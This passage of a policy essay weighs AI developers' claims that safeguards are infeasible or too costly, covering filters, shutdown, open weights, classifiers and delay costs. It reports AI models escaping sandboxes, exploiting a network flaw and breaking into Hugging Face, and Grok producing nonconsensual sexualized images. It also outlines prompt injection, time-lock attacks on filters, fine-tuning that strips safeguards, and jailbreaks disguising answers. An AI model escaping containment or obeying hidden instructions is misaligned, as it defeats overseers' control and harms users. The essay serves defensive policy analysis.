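| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the first, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong, so this is evidence of a possible improvement, not a solution. Similarly, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

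Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing always pays. They made this argument again in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. A model that has probability *p* of being right should then answer only if

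*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0,

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points and the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

A regulator could do something similar by limiting the share of wrong answers and requiring a minimum share of questions answered. Without the minimum, a model that always said "I don't know" would pass. If a developer says that hallucination is inevitable, the regulator can ask what error rate its model could reach if it declined a tenth of the questions, or half of them. The paper's argument carries extra weight because three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and were rejecting an excuse that would have suited their employer.

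### Filters that see a model only from outside

Many developers use filters, separate programs that check requests before they reach a model and answers before they reach the user. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, an attacker can write harmful requests that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones.

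The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are coded messages that are quick to write but take a long time to open, even on a fast computer. If a request that looks innocent contains a harmful instruction locked in this way, a slow and powerful model can open it, but a quick filter can't open it in time. Ball and colleagues proved a related result for filters that check answers, which can fail even if they run for longer than the model. They constructed the standard of harm used in that proof, so the result doesn't show that ordinary harmful answers, such as bomb-making instructions, are hard to recognize.

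The paper acknowledges that the model in the first proof may behave in a contrived way, but replies that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in the digital currency Ethereum in 2016. That is a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but only testing can show a regulator what share of real attacks a filter will stop.

The theorem also assumes that whoever builds the filter doesn't trust the model and can't use its inner workings. A hospital that rents a model from a developer may be in that position, but the developer isn't. It can retrain its model to refuse harmful requests, examine the model's internal activity, or run a slower and more capable filter. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model. A developer that cites their theorem to show that it can't prevent misuse has misread the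 result, which supports working on the model itself.

The results about filters and watermarks also limit each other. Ball and colleagues considered filters that rewrite requests instead of blocking them, and proved that these can fail if a watermark exists that survives the same kinds of rewriting. But according to Zhang and colleagues, no watermark survives every rewriting that preserves quality. So the proof doesn't rule out a filter that can rewrite requests thoroughly, although such a filter might also change what the user asked for.

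### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI model will read. A model asked to summarize an email might instead follow a sentence in it telling the model to forward the user's files. Security officials and AI companies have warned that it may never be possible to prevent this completely. Prevention is difficult because a language model receives its user's instructions and the outside text in the same form, and has to determine which to follow.

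This warning is much less precise than the theorems. It concerns perfect protection, so it should be enough to reject a rule that no hidden instruction may ever succeed. But it doesn't justify tolerating a high success rate or letting a successful attack do serious harm.

A rule about how often a model must resist attacks isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that resists 99 percent of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100. Even at 99.9 percent, the attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, which is still a serious risk if one success can empty a bank account.

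A better rule would also limit what the model can do after it has read text from a stranger. For example, it might need the user's approval to send money, delete files or pass private information to a new address. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce this, so the protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. The approval request would have to show the actual payment or recipient, because a deceived model might describe it wrongly. If there are too many requests, users may approve them without reading them, so the rule should cover only actions that are harmful or hard to reverse.

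A developer could still object that these limits make its product slower or less useful. That would be a claim about drawbacks, which the developer could support by measuring how many tasks the limits interrupt.

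## AI developers' claims that have been put to the test

When AI developers object to a rule, they tend to predict that a safeguard will be too burdensome or say that nobody knows how to build it, and they rarely cite a theorem. Later events have tested several of these objections, and often only part of the objection held up.

### Stopping a model on the developer's own servers

In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener that this "kill switch" would impose "excessive burdens" on new models. The startup investor Y Combinator and more than 140 companies called it a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's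 *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

A developer can shut down a model running on its own computers, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. SB 1047's early wording defined a full shutdown as covering every computer controlled by "a person", which could have meant anyone with a copy. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, reproduces an amendment that narrowed this to computers controlled by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. Wiener had promised changes to satisfy open-source developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. A committee analysis for the California Assembly then described the duty as covering only models that developers "themselves control". No developer ever had to comply, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly for singling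 out models by their size and cost.

OpenAI later built a shutdown system anyway. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When that job next requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of rechecking them for every request. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request from the jobs Control Room covers.

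OpenAI's Control Room disproves any claim that a large developer cannot quickly halt a model on its own servers, at least during research. It covers all of the company's research on its most advanced models. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing a model from its public services. SB 1047 would have applied to both research and public services.

Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about the burden is still partly valid, because OpenAI has far more engineers than a startup. But a startup running one model on a few rented servers also has much less to coordinate. The firm also worried that businesses could suddenly lose a model they relied on if the state ordered its developer to shut it down, and a faster shutdown switch doesn't address that objection.

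The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to stop the job. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A regulator who wants a fast shutdown should therefore limit the total time from the model's first forbidden action to the halt.

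A large group of agents can do a lot even in 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 17.5 million tokens before the halt took effect. A halt also cannot undo what a model has already done elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

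A government can't count on being able to shut down a rogue AI by cutting off its electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough. In two recent cases, backup power also kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. This strengthens the argument for requiring developers to have a working off switch of their own.

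### Recalling a model after its release

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Meta, then the best-known American company doing this, objected that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* compares tracing the use of such models to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

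"Unrealistic" is too vague to test, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a precise version of the objection from the 2025 International AI Safety Report: once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can withdraw all the existing copies.

Developers' claim that they cannot shut down every copy of a model after releasing its weights has held up. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA only to researchers it had approved, but within about a week somebody posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate. A kill switch inside the model would not have helped, because people who have the weights can run them with software that ignores the switch. A developer could keep part of the model on its own servers, but then it would not really have released the model.

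Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded, so a rule requiring them to do so would amount to a ban on releasing weights. Y Combinator was therefore right about the bill's broadest reading. But the inability to recall copies is a poor argument against testing models and adding safeguards before release, because a regulator who wrongly allows the release of unsafe weights cannot reverse the mistake, whereas a company can withdraw an unsafe model that runs only on its own servers.

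### Safeguards that survive release

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish its weights, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on examples they choose. O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently defeat existing safeguards. In early 2025, a developer could have argued that nobody knew how to make a safeguard withstand fine-tuning.

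Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tried to stop a model from learning dangerous facts. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on all of it. For the others, software searched each training document for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on weapons-relevant biology.

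The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8 to 9 percent of the collection. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the final stage of training to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model.

The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. On the original questions, a model could easily beat random guessing without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The researchers therefore made one test from questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. In another, the model had to assess each answer without seeing the alternatives.

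The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test and about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models and compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of harmful material.

| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | Holds | Fails quickly |
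| Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology | Holds for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Giving the model a passage that contains the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning and then giving it the passage | Fails | Fails |

The first row matters because many companies fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident. Combining the two methods gives some protection against each of the first three attacks, but nothing the team tried withstood the fourth.

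The experiment shows that a safeguard can survive substantial fine-tuning, but not how much protection the method would give a leading model. The models were small and could not hold a conversation, and the team stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the standard test. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it had learned.

The attack also took fairly little computing, about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably manage thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain, since the set they used, with its test questions and companion sets, cost more than $200,000 to make. But someone who already has the dangerous documents can show them to the model, which is the attack that filtering cannot stop.

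Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behavior. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. They also tried teaching their models false biology, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores.

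A developer can therefore no longer claim that all safeguards on open weights disappear after a few hundred training steps, though it can still say that nobody has built one that stops a skilled attacker with the right documents. Several large developers have also reported filtering their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it measured success, so a regulator could start by asking for those details.

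### Correcting what a model says about a person

European data protection law gives people the right to have false information about them corrected. When Italy's privacy regulator allowed ChatGPT back into the country in April 2023, it said OpenAI would let people ask for inaccurate information to be erased but considered correcting it technically impossible "as of now". A year later the privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about him but could not correct the date.

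Developers made a broader claim during the drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint response from model providers, states that "there is no way to remove data from already-trained models".

If this claim means that nobody can change a fact inside a trained model, it was already false when OpenAI made it. In 2022, researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and elsewhere found and changed the weights that a model used to recall particular facts. One edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They later made thousands of such edits at once in a model with six billion parameters. But other researchers found that an edited model often fails to draw obvious conclusions from the new fact. For example, it may give the wrong age for a person whose date of birth was changed. They also found that many successive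 edits can damage a model's other abilities.

Removing information from a trained model is harder, and the developers' claim has held up better here. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed "unlearning" methods, which try to do this, and describe them as vulnerable to attack and prone to side effects. They also quote research suggesting that fine-tuning usually changes a model's capabilities only superficially, so information hidden from ordinary users may still be available to someone who fine-tunes the model.

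However, the claim covers only already-trained models. The filtering experiment shows that a developer can leave a subject out when it trains a model from scratch, so a regulator could require the developer to remove a person's data before the next full training run. This would be slower than a correction, and finding one person's data would be hard if others share the name.

A developer can also block or correct an answer without changing the model. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT's answers broke off whenever they reached the name "David Mayer". OpenAI explained that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. The incident showed that the company could block a name across its service, but such a block can also cause serious problems for everyone else with that name. A better remedy is to have the model look up a reliable source before it answers. In 2025, noyb filed another complaint,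 for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, though noyb objected that the falsehood might still be in the model.

Whether that is good enough depends on the right in question. A regulator can test the answers if the law protects people from false statements, but correct answers are not evidence of compliance if the law requires the company to erase the data.

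### What developers accepted in the European code

The joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which does not name the companies behind it, also objects to "measures that are not technically feasible or risk disclosing sensitive data". It says these problems are particularly evident in the rules on model parameters, how often to report, and public transparency. But a developer knows how many parameters its model has, so reporting the number is technically easy, even if the developer may have a good reason to keep it secret.

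Most of the AI developers' objections concerned effort, trade secrets or the limits of the AI Act. The final code, published in July 2025, met some of these objections in full, some in part and others not at all.

| Objection to the second draft | What the final code requires |
|---|---|
| Repeating evaluations every six months is "overly burdensome" | An updated report on the developer's most capable models every six months, with exceptions, for example if the model has not changed |
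| Outside assessment should be optional | Outside assessment, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or no qualified assessor is available |
| The code should drop its detailed rules for protecting stored weights | A list of protections, which a developer may replace with others that achieve the same aims |
| A contact point for copyright complaints has doubtful value | A contact point and a way to complain |
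| The ban on training on piracy sites is too broad | A ban on collecting text from sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent infringers |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the code. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI's head of global affairs also asked California to treat companies that signed it as complying with the state's own rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI would probably not have asked for this if it thought the code was unworkable, though it had an interest in following one set of rules instead of two.

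The signatures don't prove that the original objections were false, because the drafters had softened several of the measures. Nobody tested whether companies could have met the second draft. The change to the rules on weights was probably an improvement, since it replaced a list of prescribed methods with something closer to a performance standard.

The six-monthly deadline is a clearer test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's newer AI law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to reconsidering at least every six months whether to update its model reports. Evidently it can manage a six-monthly review, but deciding whether a report needs updating takes much less work than repeating every evaluation, so the part of the objection about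 repeated testing is still unresolved.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision is evidence that the safety measures were technically infeasible.

### Training without copyrighted text

OpenAI's best-known claim of impossibility is about copyright, not safety, but it is unusually easy to check. The company wrote in evidence to a British House of Lords committee, published in January 2024, that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It added that training only on old books and drawings in the public domain might be an interesting experiment but would not produce systems that meet present needs.

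In June 2025 a group including EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute ran a larger version of that experiment. They collected the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under licenses that let anyone reuse it. Its 30 sources include scientific papers, computer code, government documents and old books. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one trillion and two trillion tokens respectively.

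Comma performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing and much unlicensed text. It was relatively good at code and academic subjects and weaker on some tests of common sense. So developers can train a useful language model without using text whose owners have not given permission.

OpenAI's sentence still holds if read literally, because most openly licensed text is under copyright; the license works only because someone owns the rights. More importantly, the sentence was about "leading" models, and Comma matched small models from 2023, the year OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4. Developers of strong models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and Comma's longer run already had to repeat much of its text. The experiment doesn't show that open text alone could have produced GPT-4, let alone the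 leading models of 2026.

Part of that gap comes from competition. A developer that leaves out most books and newspapers will probably fall behind rivals that use them. A rule that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, except against rivals in countries without the rule.

Developers can also buy permission. OpenAI had already signed agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer when the Lords published the company's evidence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. That sum compensates for past copying and is not a market price. Still, the settlement suggests that the dispute over books is mostly about how much developers should pay, and an objection to the price is much weaker than a claim of impossibility.

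### Grok and sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not examine the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented.

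Neither X nor xAI, which makes Grok, claimed that preventing this was infeasible. Musk came closest when he wrote that hostile prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected, but he promised to fix any such bug immediately. The case shows that a company can act quickly under pressure, though a quick change may achieve little.

On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's public account. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not make the images less harmful. Britain's regulator opened an investigation on January 12. Two days later, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

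The public account was producing fewer sexualized images, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them. Reuters reporters gave it photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often stating that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. In the days after the announcement, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In late January it complied with 29 of 43. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few requests the difference could easily be due to chance.

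The reporters told Grok exactly what was wrong with the request, so these attacks took no ingenuity. They also gave the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Those refusals would have been strong evidence against any claim by xAI that a model can't be built to refuse such requests, although they don't show that the rivals would resist more skillful users. Under the EU ban that took effect on December 2, 2026, a regulator could repeat the test in every version of a product, including those the company left out of its announcement.

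## Checking the price put on an AI safeguard

A developer may accept that a safeguard works and still call it too costly. "Too costly" can refer to at least five different expenses, each of which leaves its own records.

| Cost | Record that would verify it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Logs of chip time for the same requests, with and without the safeguard | It describes one design, which may not be the cheapest |
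| Useful requests refused | A random sample of refusals, read by outsiders | An average hides the users who are refused most often |
| Staff and testing | Payroll by project, and invoices from outside testers | It may include work the company would have done anyway |
| Delay to release | Release plans and test results dated before the dispute | The model may have been late for other reasons |
| Business lost to rivals | Lost contracts, and the reasons customers gave | Customers may have left over price or quality |

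A cost estimate should count only the expense that the rule adds. A company that already runs a safeguard would pay almost nothing extra if the law required it, while a competitor without one would pay the full cost.

### What it costs to screen for weapons

Developers have published more about the cost of computing than about the other four costs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are AI filters that block exchanges with Claude that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" that defines what to allow and block.

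In Anthropic's tests, the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers safeguard cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 percent. The company's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the safeguard added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. According to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, that increase was not statistically significant.

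A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared that design with three newer ones. The paper counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew harmful detail on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost of screening (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
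| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute needed to run the safeguard rose before it fell. Attackers had learned to get past the older design by having Claude disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checked each answer together with the question could detect this, but it used 50% more compute than the older design.

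The savings came from using the expensive classifier less often. Suppose it costs 1 unit per exchange. If a first stage costs *a* and passes on a share *e* of the traffic, the average cost is

*a* + *e*.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 percent of exchanges to it, so the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the second classifier's compute. The last design replaced the first classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. A probe adds almost no compute. In an example using open models, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe passed on 5.5 percent of exchanges, so the average fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

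The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older design's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. If the older design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Claude, the new one adds about 0.8 percent, which fits the figure of roughly 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic calculated that figure for Claude Opus 4. The classifiers cost about the same whichever model they guard, so they add a higher percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sold for a fifth of the price of Opus 4, so they might add nearer 5 percent to its cost.

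In a like-for-like comparison, the final design refused about a third less than the older one, not 87 percent less as Anthropic reports. Anthropic's figure compares 0.38 percent with 0.05 percent, but those rates come from different tests. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on real traffic, it refused 0.073 percent. Two of the other designs refused less than the final one.

Claude refuses only 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000, and some of those deserved refusal. But the refused requests probably come from a small group of users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If scientists in the affected fields send 1 percent of requests and receive all the refusals, Claude refuses them 5 percent of the time. A developer should therefore report the refusal rate for those scientists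 separately.

A cheaper safeguard is not an improvement if it protects less. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final design and achieved one serious breach in 198,000 attempts. One breach is too few to prove that the design is stronger than the old one, since the true rate could be as high as 28 per million. But nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the main testing program had found such attacks on the design with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of work and automated tools.

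Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI similarly uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation is about biology, and runs a second one that needs more computing power only if it is. A developer that now says screening would add a quarter to its computing costs is basing that estimate on an outdated design. The developer's logs might still support the figure, so a regulator should ask which design the developer tested and how many attacks that design stopped.

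### About a month of progress

Even the first version's 24 percent looks modest beside the speed at which AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, it makes up for an overhead of *h* after *t* months, where

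*g*^(*t*/12) = 1 + *h*, so *t* = 12 × ln(1 + *h*) / ln(*g*).

With *h* = 0.24 and *g* = 13, this gives

*t* = 12 × 0.215 / 2.565 ≈ 1.0 month.

With the safeguard, a developer can offer the same performance at the same cost about a month later than without it. The length of this delay depends on how fast costs are falling.

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to make up for 24% | Time to make up for 1% |
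|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (a score that AI has only just reached) | 18 days | less than a day |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI's average) | 31 days | 1.4 days |
| 4.7-fold (a score that AI reached two years ago) | 51 days | 2.3 days |
| 3.2-fold (one mathematics test) | 67 days | 3.1 days |

The last rate is the lowest of several estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study. Its own estimate is that prices fall 5- to 10-fold each year, which would offset a 24 percent increase in five to seven weeks.

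The comparison has limits, because a rival without the safeguard is also getting cheaper and still has its advantage after a month. Cheaper chips lower the cost of the model and the classifier together, so they don't reduce the percentage. Anthropic reduced it from 24 percent to 1 percent by redesigning the safeguard.

Epoch AI also measured prices rather than developers' costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium when a level of performance is new, which would exaggerate the early fall. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

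A small percentage can also be a large sum. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went on answering customers, a safeguard that added 24 percent to that half would cost about $1.2 billion a quarter, and one that added 1 percent would cost about $50 million.

A developer also can't always buy more chips. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. With a fixed number of chips, a developer whose safeguard adds a 24 percent overhead can serve only 1/1.24, or 81 percent, as many requests, so during a shortage it has to turn customers away instead of paying for more chips.

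### Staff and testing

Salaries and testing cost a large developer much less than computing. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for a year at $1 million each, they would have cost $29 million, less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its late-2026 rate. At $200 an hour, the 1,700 hours of testing would add about $350,000.

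This cost may grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI admits they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Writing one for every run could take far more staff time than building a classifier once, and training might have to wait for review.

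### What a delay costs

A delay of *d* days puts a developer as far behind as an overhead of

13^(*d*/365) − 1,

if costs are falling 13-fold a year. Eleven days are equivalent to 8 percent, six weeks to 34 percent, and 90 days to 88 percent. Delay can therefore easily cost more than screening does, so developers have more reason to complain about it.

OpenAI delayed its own work several times in 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. It had planned to release the model in October, and it released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra revenue that a better model would have brought in.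 It probably also reused some of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI also paused training twice. In August, it stopped some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

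The second pause lasted 11 days, but it may have delayed the next model by more or less than that. Engineers could prepare other work during the pause, and OpenAI may have been able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers, which it badly needed to do. But restarting a large training run takes time. A regulator should compare the planned date of each project milestone with the date it was reached, instead of multiplying the length of the pause by a daily cost.

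OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the shift toward safety would have a cost but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If he is right, the trust a company gains offsets part of the cost, and an honest estimate would subtract that part.

The cost to the developer can also differ greatly from the cost to everyone else. Suppose a new model will bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and cause harm worth 400 if it is not, with a 10 percent chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now is worth

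0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

Suppose two months of testing would show for certain whether the model is safe, but would reduce the benefits to 95. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, so the expected benefit is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5, and society gains 35.5 from the delay. But if the developer receives all the benefits and bears only a tenth of the harm, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 40 = 86 to the developer, slightly more than the 85.5 from waiting. The developer can therefore truthfully say that the delay would cost it money, even though the delay would benefit society.

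Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a more general form of this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, people learn about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting, and wider use is irreversible. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far a company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns more. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, which matters because companies prepare less if they expect a regulator to back down.

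The proof makes the demanding assumption that the regulator can calculate the best path from its own information. But the proof supports a waiting period that can shorten or lengthen with the test results, rather than a fixed one. A developer would then have a reason to produce good evidence early.

### When rivals might skip the safeguard

Developers often say that they could afford a safeguard if their rivals had to adopt it too. Anthropic made a similar argument when, in February 2026, it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Earlier versions of the policy had committed the company to pause if it could not provide the required safeguards in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry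 should do.

The competitive argument against safeguards is weak when they are inexpensive. Anthropic has used classifiers to screen for weapons requests to its most capable models since May 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. It might have grown faster without the classifiers, but their 1 percent cost clearly did not ruin the company. The argument is much stronger against long pauses, which could make a developer lose its lead.

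In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Many signatories presumably own shares in companies that a slowdown would hurt, which makes their concern more credible. They also made an infeasibility claim, because they thought the tools for a slowdown did not yet exist.

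By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, according to Siddiqui. Altman told Oreskovic that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed shared standards instead. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time their models reached a new level of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, points out that the proposal doesn't define the first level or the evidence needed to pass it. Nobody can estimate the cost of the proposal until both are defined.

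Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) was more specific. It proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By the formula above, falling that far behind would set a developer back as much as an overhead of 52 to 88 percent, which is why no company would volunteer to wait alone.

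### Why this supports a common rule

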